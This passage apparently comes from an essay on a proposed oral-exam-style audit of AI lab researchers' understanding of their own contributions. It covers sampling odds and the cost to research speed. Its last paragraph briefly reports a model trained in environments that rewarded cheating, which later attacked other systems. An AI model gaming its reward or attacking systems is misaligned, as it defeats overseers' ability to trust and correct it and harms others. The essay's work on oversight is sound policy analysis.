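The proposed audit resembles the oral examination for a doctorate:

1. The auditor chooses a contribution, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. It may include hundreds of separate code changes.
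2. The people responsible explain it in a meeting, without help from AI. They don't each have to understand everything, but at least one of them must understand each key aspect.
3. The auditor grades their understanding. They need a thorough grasp of the design, of how the code behaves and of the process they followed, and good familiarity with the results. They don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully do so.
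4. If they fail, they must pause work on the contribution and any release that depends on it until they correct the problem. They can appeal.
5. If a team fails repeatedly, the company suspends its authority to release anything, withdraws the affected releases and adds safeguards.

Auditors would examine only a sample, so the meetings themselves would take little time. If a team doesn't understand 10% of its contributions, twenty random audits would have an 88% chance of including at least one of these. If it doesn't understand 2%, the chance would be 33%. Audits are therefore much better at exposing a careless team than at finding a single piece of dangerous work.

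Most of the added time would go to preparation, because any contribution might be chosen and researchers would have to understand all of them. That time is part of *r* in the speed-up formula. If understanding the work took 5% of the original time, research could become up to 20 times as fast, compared with 5 times if a full review took 20%. Preparation would therefore slow research less than reading every line, but it would still limit speed, as Bodkin and colleagues intend.

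Nobody has yet shown that researchers who pass such an audit catch more of their AI systems' mistakes. Auditors would also need to know the work almost as well as the researchers do, and most people with that knowledge work for the laboratories. Bodkin and colleagues want laboratories to embed independent auditors, who could see confidential work without publishing it.

The audits would also miss some of the most important safety problems. They would not have required anyone at Anthropic to explain why a model trained in faulty environments later attacked other systems. But they might have revealed that the people responsible for an environment didn't know it rewarded cheating, and Anthropic could then have fixed the environment before training a model in it.
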